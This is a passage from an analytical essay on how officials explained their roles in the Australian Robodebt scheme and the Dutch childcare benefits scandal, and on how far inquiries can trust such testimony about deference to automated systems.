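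The witnesses who cited trust in their defence mostly meant trust in other people rather than in software. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, said he had relied on his officials' advice that no change in the law was necessary. The commission found that he had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the officials had changed their position. Morrison rejected the finding. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, called the omission from the Cabinet proposal an oversight. The commission concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and had stayed silent because Morrison wanted the savings.

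Stuart Robert, a later minister responsible for the scheme, testified that he had defended it in public despite serious private doubts, because a cabinet minister has a duty to support the government's position. This deference to colleagues resembles the sense of duty without accountability that Bandura describes. But Robert was explaining himself after the scheme had collapsed, and he may have cited duty because it sounds better than ambition or fear.

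Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned the department's leaders in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. She neither trusted the system unthinkingly nor disowned responsibility, but she had no power to change how the software calculated debts. Other front-line staff had instructions to send people who called for help back to the online system.

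The Robodebt evidence therefore helps a lot in explaining why leaders kept an unlawful system, but little in explaining why someone with an override button might not use it. Many of those leaders had received warnings and could have paid for better legal advice, so the cost of checking does not excuse them. They had stronger reasons to avoid finding out, since accurate advice would have removed the promised savings.

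Holding individuals responsible took much longer than adopting the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, after first declining.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

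In the Netherlands, officials did review individual cases that software had selected. The tax administration pays parents childcare benefit in advance and later recovers any overpayment. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory.

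Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewing officials received no explanation for a high score. They could not tell whether the score came from an implausible number of childcare hours or only from a foreign passport. An official who doubted the score therefore could not check the reason for it, and had to investigate the whole application or ask the parents for more documents.

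The software selected parents for investigation, but people and rules caused much of the harm. A fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency because it suspected that most of them were cheating. The authorities also interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the entire year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, so a missing payment of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

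A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It found that the government, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned a month later. Parliament could have softened the law, and ministers could have asked it to. The highest administrative court could have required proportionate repayments, but it upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

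The testimony of Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, shows that the organisation had in-house expertise. In 2017 she wrote a memo advising that the administration had wrongly stopped one group's benefits and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Like Taylor in Australia, she saw the error but lacked the authority to correct it.

Officials had been under strong pressure from above since 2013, when news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits caused a political scandal. Members of parliament demanded a tougher approach, and the tax administration was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its extra anti-fraud work. An official under such pressure has a reason to treat a suspicious application as fraud, whether a model or a tip-off raised the suspicion.

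Each ministry could also treat the harshness as partly the other's problem, because the social affairs ministry was responsible for the childcare benefit rules and the finance ministry for the tax administration that applied them. This looks like Bandura's diffusion of responsibility, but the ministries had divided the work before anyone introduced the risk model.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy more widely and published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in February 2024. It again blamed all three branches of the state, and warned that a similar scandal could still happen. Neither inquiry offers much evidence that officials harmed parents because a computer made them feel less guilty. Many officials apparently believed they were catching fraudsters, which is closer to engaged followership than to displaced responsibility.

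### Front-line staff and managers

Taylor and Palmen were unusual, since most employees with doubts don't write to the head of their department. But the gap between staff and managers also appears where there was no scandal. Adensamer and colleagues cite research by Angèle Christin on criminal courts and online newsrooms, in which managers praised their algorithms as effective while employees avoided using them as much as possible. They also cite evidence that staff with little say tend to accept decisions from such systems without question.

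That makes a signature poor evidence of who decided. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* points out that a log records an approval as a human decision but not whether approving was the only practical choice. The organisation can later blame the reviewer who approved the decision or say that the system acted alone, whichever suits it better. The second defence can amount to agency laundering.

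An inquiry should ask front-line staff and managers different questions, because "I had no choice" may be an accurate description of a caseworker's job but is much harder to believe from the person who set the caseload. It should ask caseworkers how many files they had to finish, whether they could see the reason for a flag, and what happened to colleagues who overrode one. It should ask managers what they knew about the software's errors when they bought or defended it.

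### How far to believe the answers

Even honest people can be wrong about their own motives. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they praised its quality and none gave its position as the reason. A caseworker who says they confirmed a flag because the software is accurate may likewise be giving a plausible reason instead of the real one.

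People can also say one thing about responsibility and act differently. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants judging people who had followed selfish advice assigned slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser (37.8 versus 35.7 on the study's scale). But when they could punish the person who had followed the advice, they were no more lenient if it came from a human. Surveys about responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to whom people will punish for a mistake.

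Witnesses have stronger reasons than survey respondents to choose their words carefully. A manager who admits doubting a system must explain why they kept using it, so it is safer to say they trusted it. A junior employee is safer saying they had no power to object. Both claims are sometimes true, and the Robodebt hearings contain good examples of staff who were powerless to object. But some of the evidence for both efficient delegation and moral disengagement comes from statements that would have helped the witness even if they were false.

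Documents written before anyone expected an inquiry are more reliable than what senior officials later remember. The Australian legal advice of 2014 and Palmen's memo of 2017 show what people inside the organisations had already worked out. However, such documents are better evidence of what people knew than of their motives. If a memo went unanswered, the recipient may have been too busy to read it, been afraid of the minister or preferred not to know.

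Inquiries also examine only disasters. If caseworkers confirmed 1,000 fraud flags, of which 950 were right and 50 were wrong, an inquiry into the 50 errors would find that the caseworkers had followed the software every time, and might conclude that deference caused the harm. But they would also have followed the software in the 950 correct decisions, which the inquiry would not examine. The Australian and Dutch inquiries were right to concentrate on the victims, but their findings can't show how often following a system turns out well, or whether people who defer with good results have different reasons from those who defer with bad ones.
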